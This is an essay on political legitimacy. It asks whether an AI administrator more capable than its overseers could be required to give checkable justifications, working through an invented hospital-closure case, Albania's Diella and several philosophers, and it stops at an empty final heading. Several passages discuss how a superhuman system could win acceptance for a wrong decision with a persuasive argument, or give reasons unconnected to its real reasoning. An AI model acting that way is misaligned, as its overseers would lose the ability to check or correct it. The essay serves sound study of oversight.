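# Requiring an AI Government to Justify Its Decisions Checkably, and What Legibility Costs

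## What an AI government would be asked to show

Governments usually have to give reasons for what they do. Courts publish opinions, ministries publish assessments of the laws they draft, and central bankers defend their interest rates before legislatures. This works because someone who receives the reasons can judge them. A legislature's staff economists, for example, can check whether inflation has met its target and, if it hasn't, whether the bank's explanation is sound.

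An *AI administrator* is an AI system that makes binding public decisions and is more capable than the people who oversee it. No government is known to have one. If one did, the people hearing its reasons would understand less than the system giving them, and it is not obvious how useful the old custom of giving reasons would then be. Should such a system have to justify its decisions in terms that citizens or auditors can verify, and could it? How much worse would public policy get if a government rejected every decision that lacked such a justification?

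Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, traces the difficulty to the assumption in theories of government that governors and governed have minds of roughly the same kind and reach. Rost borrows a standard division of accountability into transparency (outsiders can see what an institution does and why), answerability (the institution must defend itself before some forum) and the power to impose sanctions. For a central bank these are separate safeguards, so a secretive bank can still face hard questions and lose its governor. Rost argues that where the overseer is far less capable than the institution, all three weaken together, because each depends on somebody's ability to judge the institution's performance independently. Rost assumes a system that at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problem does not depend on the system being malevolent.

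### Twelve hospitals

Take an invented region with 12 hospitals. An AI administrator in charge of its health services proposes to close three of them and to spread their wards, staff and ambulances over the other nine. One of the three is the only hospital in its town. Along with the plan comes a *justification*, meaning the reasons and evidence submitted to show that the decision is right. It would have to claim at least this much:

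- The new arrangement costs less than the present one, by a stated sum, after redundancy payments and new buildings.
- The plan is lawful, including any limits on travel time to an emergency department and any duty to consult residents.
- Over the next ten years it will avert a forecast number of deaths, because busier surgical teams do better work, and this number already allows for patients who die on longer ambulance rides.
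- It is fair between the towns, including the one that loses its only hospital.
- No better plan exists. That covers the other 219 ways of closing three hospitals out of 12, and also every plan that closes two or four, or closes none and moves services around.

Much of the disagreement about AI administrators comes from differences in what people can check. An accountant can recalculate the costs of a decision, but nobody can verify a ten-year forecast of its effects in advance.

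### An account, a set of reasons, a test

Residents who demand an "explanation" of the closures may want quite different things.

People may want to know how the AI administrator reached its decision, including which records it read, which forecasts it ran, and which plans it dropped and when. This account can be accurate even if the plan is bad. It matters most to someone who suspects wrongdoing, for example that one hospital's managers falsified the data the administrator used.

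People who ask an AI government to justify a plan may want reasons that show the plan is right, even if those reasons played no part in choosing it. A judge can reach a verdict on a hunch and then write an opinion that fully supports it, and the appeal court reviews the opinion. An AI administrator could likewise choose a plan through a calculation no human can read, then write a sound argument for it that people can follow. But such an argument reveals little about what drove the choice, so it does not reassure anyone who worries about a hidden motive.

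Or they may accept a proof or a test that a checker can run without understanding the reasons for the decision. For example, if somebody claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and offers the factors 83 and 97 as evidence, anyone with a calculator can multiply the two and confirm the claim without knowing how the factors were found. In the hospital case, a program could compare the new travel time from every address with the legal maximum and list any violations.

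### Legible and checkable

A justification is *legible* to a reader who can follow it and would notice an error in it. It is *checkable* by a *checker* who accepts it when the decision is right and cannot be persuaded to accept a justification for a wrong decision. The checker, usually called the verifier in experiments with AI models, is whoever or whatever judges the justification, such as a citizen, an auditor, a court or a weaker AI. Both properties depend on who is reading. A file on the 12 hospitals may be legible to a health economist with a month to spare but not to most of the people who live near the hospitals.

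Checkability has two requirements, which are in tension. *Completeness* means that right decisions get justifications the checker accepts. *Soundness* means that the checker accepts no justification for a wrong decision. The calculator test for non-primes meets both. Every number that is not prime has a pair of factors to show, and a prime such as 8,053 has none, so no liar can produce one.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A town meeting that votes down every closure is sound because it never approves a bad one, but it also blocks every good one. A council that approves every proposal is complete but not sound. Achieving both is hard, and soundness is harder than it looks when the author of the justification is more capable than the checker. The checker has to reject even the best argument for a bad decision, not just a typical one.

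A justification can be legible without being checkable. Suppose the residents get a clear ten-page summary, understand it fully, and would catch any wrong sum in it. If the summary leaves out a plan that closes a different hospital and saves more lives, checking the sums won't reveal the omission. Conversely, a computer can check a formal proof thousands of pages long that no person will ever read through, so that proof is checkable but hardly legible.

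Both definitions also assume that a decision is right or wrong by some standard. That assumption is harmless for the costs and travel times, but there is no such standard for fairness between towns. A checker who accepts the administrator's view of fairness may therefore be agreeing with it rather than verifying it.

### Opaque and incomprehensible

Rost distinguishes two kinds of reasoning that people can't follow. *Opaque* reasoning is hidden because people lack the access or tools to see it, while *incomprehensible* reasoning exceeds human understanding even with full access.

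Rost's example of plain opacity is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting it in sentencing, provided they were warned about its limits. The developer kept how COMPAS works a trade secret. But COMPAS is a simple statistical model that a patient reader could understand from the formula, so disclosure would have solved the problem, although the court could not compel it. Rost's other comparison is a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but which anyone diligent enough could in principle understand, because the judge and the reader think in the same way. Rost expects an AI administrator to be incomprehensible, and holds that better tools can fix opacity but not incomprehensibility.

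Rost then concludes that a system whose reasoning exceeds human comprehension cannot offer justifications that citizens are able to assess. This seems too quick, because it treats the reasoning process and the justification as the same thing. People can check the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, however strange the method that found them. A defender of Rost could answer that public policy is not much like factoring, and that the merits of a superior hospital plan may lie in thousands of small interactions with no short proof. That could well be right for some plans and wrong for others, but the definition of incomprehensibility does not settle which.

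The same goes for Rost's remark that an agent whose advantage comes from thinking humans cannot do would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow. Rost does not measure the loss. A demand for checkable justifications also requires less than this, because the administrator could search however it liked and submit only plans it could defend to the checker. Some good plans would still be lost because the administrator could not defend them. The *price of legibility* is the policy value lost because a government allows only decisions with a checkable justification, which is roughly the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan that can pass the check. For the hospitals, that loss might include deaths.

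### Albania's AI minister

Diella is the closest thing to an AI administrator in office, though it is still far from being one. It began in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, Albania's public services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it to his new cabinet as a minister to tackle corruption (Courthouse News, *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, 2025), and it was to handle public procurement. Legally, the appointment amounted to less, because the presidential decrees that named the government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence.

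In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who directs AI at the state agency that built Diella, said the plan was for it to draft the terms of a tender, suggest who should be eligible to bid, and estimate the maximum price from past contracts and other state data. He stressed that responsibility stays with the human who accepts the suggestion. The Council of Ministers' description of Diella's mission, reproduced in javanews.al's *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, covers access to services, digital documents and the use of AI in important sectors, but not awarding contracts.

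More than a year on, procurement was still mostly a plan. In November 2026 Rama presented a centralised procurement model in which AI will analyse risk and prepare paperwork. The following year's budget will be the first to include it, according to *Rama on the new procurement model*, a report on albeu.com. In a video message for the occasion, reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella's avatar cited more than 3 million interactions and help with more than 160,000 documents on e-Albania, and described the overhaul of procurement as a task still to come. So there is decent evidence, though from the government itself, that Diella helps people get certificates, but no clear sign that it has ever chosen the winner of a tender.

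Whether it gives reasons is less clear. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026, for the public broadcaster RTSH) dates Rama's announcement of a second system, Gjoni, to 17 November. In that announcement, Rama also promised that losing bidders would be able to go through every page of the process, which would be "manually auditable", in the words quoted in *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. He was promising a future record of how a decision was made, and did not mention reasons why the winner deserved to win.

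Bidders have reason to want the history. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, has reported that prosecutors are investigating the heads of the agency that built Diella over suspected tender rigging. No court has convicted them, and Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital government whom the journalists interviewed, asked who controls the system's data and who vouches for its integrity. Even a good argument for a particular award would not settle those questions.

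Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, but the court refused on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), it refused on procedural grounds, because the provisions laid down no general rules that it could review and the members lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers. The refusal was therefore not a finding that the appointment was constitutional, as the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV states outright in *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке*.

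The full decision followed on 9 November. The judges describe Diella as an instrument for processing tender data, a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have decided the merits, and they held that a minister must be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), a 24-ore news report.

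The majority went beyond procedure in one respect, writing that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official to whom the law gives a power remains accountable for whatever a machine does in exercising it. They also set conditions for public bodies that use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human oversight, data protection, safeguards against discrimination, and the possibility of suspending a system if someone may have tampered with its data. The list does not include a duty to explain particular decisions.

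This tells Albanians whom to blame, but it doesn't specify what the accountable official must be able to check before signing. That omission hardly matters while the machine drafts tender documents that a competent official can read and correct. It would matter a great deal if an AI administrator drafted the hospital plan, because a health minister who could not assess the plan would be accountable for it in name only.

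People disagree about what must come with that plan before anyone could rightly impose it on the town that loses its hospital. Some people hold that the government owes the residents reasons they can follow themselves, even if the plan is excellent. Others think a good enough record of results can stand in for reasons. A more practical proposal is to send the full justification to expert auditors, who have the time and training that residents lack and can refuse the plan on their behalf. Still others doubt that any human checker, expert or not, can tell whether a plan is right if people could not have devised it.

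## The view that citizens are owed reasons they can follow

Some people hold that the government would wrong the residents by closing their hospital without giving them reasons they can follow, even if the hospital plan would avert as many deaths as the AI administrator forecasts, would cost the amount stated in the file, and had no better alternative. This view seems to put courtesy ahead of lives, so its supporters need a good argument.

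Their complaint concerns *legitimacy*, meaning a government's right, and not merely its power, to impose decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy by their criteria. Pure instrumentalists consider only results. Pure proceduralists consider only how a government decides, for instance whether the people affected can understand the process and contribute to it. Danaher thinks both views have ugly consequences, since an instrumentalist could approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a proceduralist could approve of a respectful process that led to disaster. He therefore counts both results and procedure, and accepts that a government may have to trade one against the other.

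### Why knowing best does not settle who rules

Danaher models his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund sets out in order to resist it. Estlund's target is *epistocracy*, or rule by the people who know most. As Danaher restates it, the argument for epistocracy runs:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others whatever procedure produced them, and people should judge the legitimacy of procedures by those outcomes.
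2. In any society, some group has better knowledge of these outcomes than everyone else.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when that group has sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds authority.

People who dislike the conclusion often deny the second premise, that such an elite exists. An AI administrator would make that reply much weaker. Rost points out that Robert Dahl, a political scientist who criticised rule by wise guardians, relied partly on the fact that no human group had ever shown the necessary competence.

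Estlund argues that superior knowledge doesn't confer authority, even when the experts really have it. A dietitian may know better than you do what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to choose your meals. He also holds that a government must be able to justify its procedures to people with reasons they can understand. Even honest experts can fail to give such reasons, because they can't put everything they know into words or can't explain it in terms other people understand.

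Danaher extends the worry to *algocracy*, a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. His own argument has two premises:

5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
6. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for participation and comprehension.
7. Therefore reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimacy.

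The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which Danaher tests on software that selects people for tax investigation. He argues that taxpayers need to know more than that the software picks out likely evaders, because a government that respects people as moral equals must let them scrutinise the factors that make the software effective. They need not follow every detail. He doesn't say exactly how much they must be able to follow beyond the general idea, and critics and defenders of an AI administrator could argue about that for a long time.

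Danaher supports the sixth premise with the example of Amazon warehouses, where software puts goods wherever there is space. Workers understand the purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. He expects the same in government, because trade secrecy protects many systems, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program interacts with older ones. But he was writing about data mining. Unlike the tax software, an AI administrator could answer questions from every resident who asked. That might make government easier to understand than it is now, if the answers were true.

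Danaher's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He argues that algocracy threatens legitimacy, but that people must weigh this threat against benefits such as catching more tax evaders and perhaps treating minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

### What the government would have to explain, and to whom

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, says much more about what an explanation must contain. He holds that people who exercise power must normally use it for good ends, in the right way, and with proper authority. The hospital plan's benefits bear only on the first condition. For the other two he sets a *publicity requirement*, under which reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that power over them is exercised legitimately and with proper authority.

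Lazar argues that meeting the conditions isn't enough if citizens can't tell that they are met. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did choose her, but she can't prove it, so Lazar thinks she has given you no reason to obey. He also claims that if you can't tell whether the powerful treat you as an equal, then they don't. That seems too strong, because an employer who secretly pays everyone fairly does pay them fairly, although the staff lack an assurance they deserve. Still, the weaker claim that citizens are entitled to such assurance is enough to support a demand for explanations.

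Lazar's demands are quite specific. For the hospital plan, citizens would need to be able to find out:

- which rules the system applied, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software;
- what data the system learned from and used, and whether it is proper evidence for this decision;
- whether the system treats like cases alike, which people can test by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as how a town votes, and seeing whether the plan changes;
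- whether slightly different travel times, or another model of equal accuracy, would have closed a different hospital;
- whether the features that drove the decision are relevant to it, and whether the system mistook a correlation for a cause;
- what value judgements the designers built in;
- which people contributed to the outcome, and who authorised each of them, all the way back to the voters.

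Nearly everything on Lazar's list concerns how the decision came about. He rejects what he calls "mere justification", an argument that a decision is permissible which leaves out how and why anyone reached it. So a sound argument written after the fact would not satisfy him, even if every resident could check it. But auditors could compile much of the list for a system whose reasoning nobody understands, since they can record data, rerun tests and name officials. It would be harder to show that the features the system used were relevant. If the system relies on concepts that people don't have, nobody can say whether it acted for the right reasons.

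Lazar uses Australia's "Robodebt" system to show that an explanation can expose a rule the government should not have applied. The system sent thousands of people notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. It had spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in weeks when they earned nothing. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, adds that once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken notices without knowing how the system had handled their particular case. This is good evidence for explaining rules to the public, although it comes from a system with one crude rule that anyone could understand.

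Unlike Vredenburgh, Lazar thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community. Officials must be able to explain a decision when asked, but they needn't explain every one, and they may explain the system instead of the individual decision. Where publicity would do damage, as with military uses of AI, they can give the explanation privately to elected representatives.

Vredenburgh argues that each person has a right to an explanation. Her starting example is Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't contest the verdict. She says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put his interests to decision-makers, adjust his behaviour to the rules, and challenge mistakes. She thinks people need this ability wherever an institution has power over them and they can't reasonably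 leave it.

To establish that this need creates a right, Vredenburgh has to show that nothing less burdensome than an explanation would meet it. One such option is evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant, kept getting rejected after personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence. But the father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have seen the significance of the score. They would have needed to know why employers thought the test appropriate before they could object to it.

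Vredenburgh also has to show that the right isn't too burdensome. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while only experts can use a detailed one. She would have decision-makers state the main rules and the main reasons for them, and would provide experts to help people use this information for free. Her model is the caseworker who could tell a welfare claimant which signature was missing. A complicated system could still make the decisions while a simpler set of rules explained them.

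Simplified rules may describe the system wrongly, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading explanation could give people an illusion of understanding. Even an accurate explanation would not give the residents a justification they could check. They would learn the main reasons for closing their hospital, which is enough to start an argument with the minister but not enough to tell whether the plan was right.

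### A well-meaning ruler whom nobody understands

Rost disputes the assumption, made so far, that somebody could write the explanation, arguing that a sufficiently capable ruler could not give one that passes the test of *public reason*. Under this test, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if a government can justify it by reasons accessible to all citizens. On Rost's account, an AI administrator governs better than people do because it thinks in ways they can't, so they can't assess whether its justifications are acceptable. Good intentions don't help, because the test concerns what citizens can judge, and they may understand a kind ruler's reasons no better than a cruel one's.

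But Rawls's test applies to the reasons a government offers, which need not match the thinking that produced the plan, as argued in the previous section. Rost must therefore also claim that nobody could explain the merits of the best plans in terms citizens can follow, and he gives no evidence about how often this is true.

Some of Rost's other objections aren't about understanding. Jürgen Habermas traces legitimate law to discussion among free and equal citizens, and an AI administrator isn't one of them. Philip Pettit holds that you are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, so even a benevolent master makes you unfree. Someone who agrees with Habermas or Pettit should still object to the hospital plan even if it comes with a perfect explanation, because they want a say in the plan or control over whoever made it.

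Rost considers the objection that he rigged the result by judging a superhuman ruler with theories written for human ones. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. He also admits that a failure may show a limit of the theory instead of a fault in the ruler, and calls for new theory to deal with it. This is a large concession, because if Rawls assumed that rulers and citizens have similar minds, the argument shows that public reason and superhuman government conflict, but not which should give way.

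In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues against Danaher that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public, not because of the opacity itself. Volkov thinks algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. It is much less clear that software can break a duty the way a secretive minister does. He concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to such systems with less force, and that critics must find other grounds for objecting to them.

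Volkov's argument does little to excuse a minister who installs an AI administrator, because the minister still has duties to the public. It would matter more if no human official remained responsible for the system. Even then, showing that a ruler has broken no duty would not show that it has a right to rule, since a storm breaks no duty either.

### Explanations that make people more dependent

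Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments owe explanations but thinks the usual kinds can leave citizens with less power. One popular kind is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have to change for a person to get a different decision. An immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she'd had more money in the bank. This helps her get the permit but not judge whether the rule makes sense, and it gives the government more influence over how she lives.

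Pamuk imagines the same method in child protection, where some authorities already use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Parents might learn from the software that they could keep their child if they cleaned the house, stopped drinking or moved to another neighbourhood. They would have little choice but to obey a system they can't question. Pamuk's objection applies to counterfactuals used as advice, whereas Lazar wants to use them to test for discrimination, which doesn't put the same pressure on anybody.

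The other popular approach is to publish technical information about the system, often with a simpler model that approximates it. Most citizens can't interpret this, so specialists must select and translate it for them. Pamuk notes that these specialists often come from the companies that built the system. They can mislead the public, and they have to make contestable judgements about what counts as bias. She thinks transparency is better than complete secrecy, but that it mainly empowers experts unless other institutions keep them in check.

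Danaher has a similar worry about human review. People can't review a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, citizens and courts will defer to them, which brings back epistocracy. He also doubts that personal AI assistants would solve the problem, because people might defer to the assistant. Vredenburgh's free experts are a partial answer, since they would work for the citizen. But a resident who can't follow the hospital plan can't easily tell whether her adviser has understood it.

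Pamuk proposes justifying the system instead of the individual decision. Officials would have to defend to the public, by standards that come out of politics, what the system is set up to achieve, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Voters could punish them for a bad answer. The residents could ask the minister why the system minimises total deaths and not the longest ambulance journey, and whether small towns lose out in most of its plans, and they wouldn't need statistical training to have an opinion on either question.

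This is the most practical proposal of the group, and it asks citizens to argue about aims and fairness, where they are most competent. But judging how well the system pursues its aims still requires experts, and a good defence of the system doesn't show that this particular closure is right. A system with sensible aims and a decent record can still make a terrible mistake in one town. Pamuk's approach also relies on people having chosen the aims. If the administrator decided for itself how to weigh deaths against travel times, the minister might be able to defend only the decision to let it do so.

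### When the best plan has no such explanation

If the administrator's best plan would avert 60 deaths over ten years but no citizen could follow the reasons for it, and the best plan it can explain to them would avert 40, then requiring an explainable plan would result in 20 more deaths.

People who think governments owe citizens intelligible reasons don't all conclude that governments must provide them regardless of what is lost by doing so. Danaher treats the choice as a trade-off and asks us to be sure we can live with it. Vredenburgh is stricter. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or concerns people's entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to follow the rules. Her standard fits punishment and welfare better than hospital closures, where residents have no rule to follow. Rost suggests restricting the AI to areas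 where people can judge its results, which would probably exclude many ten-year plans.

The residents might also vote for the 60-life plan. Lazar compares authorising secret power to consenting without knowing what you have consented to. He also thinks that a community that relies on mysterious methods governs itself less, like a person who takes every decision from a horoscope. But these residents would know which hospitals were closing and when. The only thing they wouldn't know is why this plan was the best one. Patients often accept treatments on those terms, and it seems wrong to say that they haven't consented.

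Lazar allows a sufficiently important goal to override the lack of legitimacy, and saving 20 lives might qualify. But to use this exception, the government would have to know that the plan would save the 20 extra lives, and nobody can follow the reasons for believing that. If ministers take the administrator's word, the exception covers any plan for which the administrator claims a large enough benefit. They need evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the plan.

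Medicine often has such evidence. Lazar accepts that a patient may sensibly choose a drug that works better for unknown reasons, because trials can measure its effects and patients can generally trust doctors whose interests align with theirs. He thinks these conditions are often missing when governments use AI. They would be missing for the first hospital plan, since nobody can run a trial of closing the same three hospitals. An administrator that had already reorganised the hospitals of 30 regions would have a record to examine. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, that record could count in the administrator's favour even if nobody understood how it had achieved its results.

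## The view that good results can stand in for reasons

Raz calls his account the *service conception* of authority, because he sees authority as a service to the people who obey. A directive binds you if you are more likely to do what you already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for yourself. Suppose you are crossing a tidal bay on foot and a local guide tells you to turn left. You already have reason to avoid drowning, so if walkers who obey her get across more reliably than walkers who rely on their own judgment, you ought to turn left, even if she can't explain how she reads the sand.

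Her order gives you an unusual kind of reason, because it doesn't depend on what she tells you to do. If she had told you to turn right, you would have had the same reason to turn right. Her order also replaces your own guesses about the sand, so you shouldn't average her opinion with them. But her authority extends only as far as your own reasons do. If she leads the party to a café that pays her commission, nobody is obliged to buy anything there.

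The residents of the hospital region already have reason to want fewer of their neighbours to die. If the administrator's plans have reliably saved more lives than the health ministry's, Raz's account implies that the residents should accept the closures, even though none of them can work out why these three hospitals should close. The case is harder for a town that loses its hospital, because the plan serves its people's reason to care about everyone in the region but may not serve their reason to protect their own children.

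Estlund's dietitian is a problem for Raz too, because her menu probably would help you do what you have reason to do. A defender of Raz can reply that choosing your own meals, even badly, is one of the things you have reason to do. This reply is less useful against an AI administrator, since no resident chooses a region's hospitals alone. But the residents may have reason to decide together, and then a better plan wouldn't be enough to give the administrator authority over them.

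### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses these cases to argue against a general demand that medical AI explain its advice.

He contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly everything that affects it. Doctors know much less about the body, so their explanations are often wrong. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped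 one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene got more cancer, and died more often, than those who didn't. Patients could easily have followed the reasoning behind either treatment and been misled by it.

London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how. In those areas, choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler would lead to more deaths. But he doesn't think a system should be used just because it seems to work. He wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition, after trials that compare it with ordinary care. He also wants them to keep checking it as circumstances change.

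A well-known failure shows why the restriction to specific tasks matters. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Critics took the case as evidence that people must be able to inspect such systems. London thinks it shows that the network was good at predicting deaths under existing care but unsuited to deciding who needed care. A trial of the network as a guide to admissions could also have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home.

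The same mistake is possible with hospitals. An AI administrator might predict deaths very accurately for years while all 12 hospitals are open, but that record would be poor evidence about what would happen after it closed three of them.

### Whether human officials do any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics hold machines to a standard that human officials never meet. The reasons an official gives don't describe what happened in her brain, much of which is unconscious. People are also often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing respectable ones afterwards.

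Chomanski (2022) collects evidence that this happens in court. In a 1975 study of bail hearings, judges said they had weighed a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but the researchers found that the judges mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Later researchers found the same in another setting. Others found that juvenile court judges passed harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost.

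Zerilli and his co-authors still support a legal right to an explanation from machines, but they object to the form it takes. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by physical parts or internal design. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, that is a good explanation, and a list of her neurons would be a bad one. They think judges explain themselves this way and that machines should too.

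They therefore criticise a House of Lords committee, which argued in 2018 that regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if it is less accurate. This objection to demands for a system's inner workings is much weaker against Lazar's demand to know which rules and data a system used and who authorised it, because human officials can usually provide that information.

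Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise seems doubtful. If judges don't know why they refuse bail, that is a reason to check judges more carefully rather than to check machines less.

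In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They give two arguments against holding people and algorithms to the same standard of transparency, and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher one. An AI administrator seems a good candidate for stricter treatment. People know from experience how tiredness, ambition and prejudice affect other people, so they have some idea when to distrust an official's reasons, but they have no such experience of a mind that works differently from theirs. One system governing 30 regions could also repeat the same error in all of them, whereas a prejudiced judge affects the cases in her own court.

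Still, if stated reasons have often been fictions, they can't be all that has protected the public from bad officials. Appeals, elections and visible results must have helped, and someone who wants to rely on results can fairly point this out.

### The queen's sage and the magical box

Chomanski argues for algorithms nobody can explain through a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal trials but is biased and wants to please the nobles. She gains an adviser, a sage who looks at the same evidence and announces a verdict and her confidence in it, but never says why. Trustworthy independent auditors find that Oona judges more accurately with this advice than without it, so the adviser seems an improvement.

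In the next story Oona acquires a skill she can't put into words and becomes even more accurate. Chomanski thinks most people would welcome this, although she can no longer explain some of her verdicts. In the final story the auditors find that the sage alone would be more accurate than the two of them together, and Oona starts deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. If Oona is exactly as accurate in this story as in the previous one, Chomanski sees no reason to accept her use of a skill she can't explain but reject her reliance on the sage's unexplained verdicts.

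One could answer that a skilled Oona still makes the decision herself, whereas a deferring Oona signs what somebody else has decided. A larger problem is that the argument depends on the auditors somehow knowing which defendants were really guilty, and real courts have no such record. Chomanski's real-life evidence comes largely from statistical prediction, for example of whether a defendant will reoffend, where events eventually show whether the prediction was right.

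He does take the loss of understanding seriously. A city that held a public consultation somewhere people could reach only by helicopter would not really have consulted the public. He thinks governments do something similar when they rely on algorithms that only people with expensive training can understand, especially if the decisions fall mainly on the poor. But he concludes that voters may have little to lose, since most already know little about how officials decide. He underrates what a few informed people can do for the rest, as the campaign against Robodebt showed.

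The most explicit defence of AI government on these lines is by Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He argues from three premises:

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental values of their society, and the first purpose of politics is to work out what those values are.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
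3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

He admits that the third premise isn't yet true and tells readers to disregard the paper unless it becomes true. To test the argument, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it makes much better policy than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it does so. He thinks a society should use it.

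He answers worries about transparency by saying that a government can explain a policy by its results. Politicians don't follow all the reasoning behind an economist's proposal for a new tax system, and they care more about what it will lead to. But when they vote, they have only a forecast of the results. If the forecast comes from the box, anyone who accepts it as an explanation is trusting the box about its own policy. Politicians can at least ask a rival economist about an economist's forecast.

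Sætra doesn't apply his conclusion about the box directly to real AI, which companies build for profit and which may reflect those companies' interests. He requires that citizens keep democratic control of society's basic goals, that a council supervise the system, and that there be some way to take over if it fails. The council would face the same difficulty as the politicians. It could give the administrator the goal of reducing avoidable deaths, but it would need its own way to find out whether the administrator's plans had reduced them.

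### Legitimate without anyone knowing it

Lazar's publicity requirement is that citizens must be able to tell whether power over them is legitimate. This is an obstacle for anyone who would let good results replace reasons. Brinkmann (2023) tries to remove it in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* by arguing that legitimacy isn't transparent. He calls a value transparent if people of average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether something has it.

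His main argument is that extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate, and ordinary people can't always recognise such injustice. He describes a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. The tutors are harsher with him, his classmates mock him, and he drops out. The dean sees only high standards and banter, and the student himself may conclude that he lacked talent. If a whole society can miss injustice in this way, it can also fail to see that its government is illegitimate as a result.

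He adds that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the society they live in. If a government could be illegitimate only when its subjects could tell that it was, a regime could escape criticism by keeping them ignorant.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects that legitimacy is supposed to settle what people should do, and it can't do that if nobody can tell who has it. Brinkmann replies that settling disputes is only one of legitimacy's functions. A feminist government that tried to abolish patriarchy might have the right to rule over sexists who could never recognise that right. If he is correct, instrumentalists don't have to show that ordinary people can tell which government produces the best results.

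This supports the case for an AI administrator less than it seems to. The argument from injustice shows that a government can look acceptable and still be illegitimate, which is a reason to be more suspicious of a ruler nobody understands. The feminist example does support the opposite possibility, that a government can have a right to rule that some of its subjects can't detect. But a minister deciding whether to install an AI administrator needs reason to believe that this one would have that right. It would be sensible to ask even Lazar's genuine litter constable for proof of authority, because an impostor could wear the same uniform.

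### Who keeps the score

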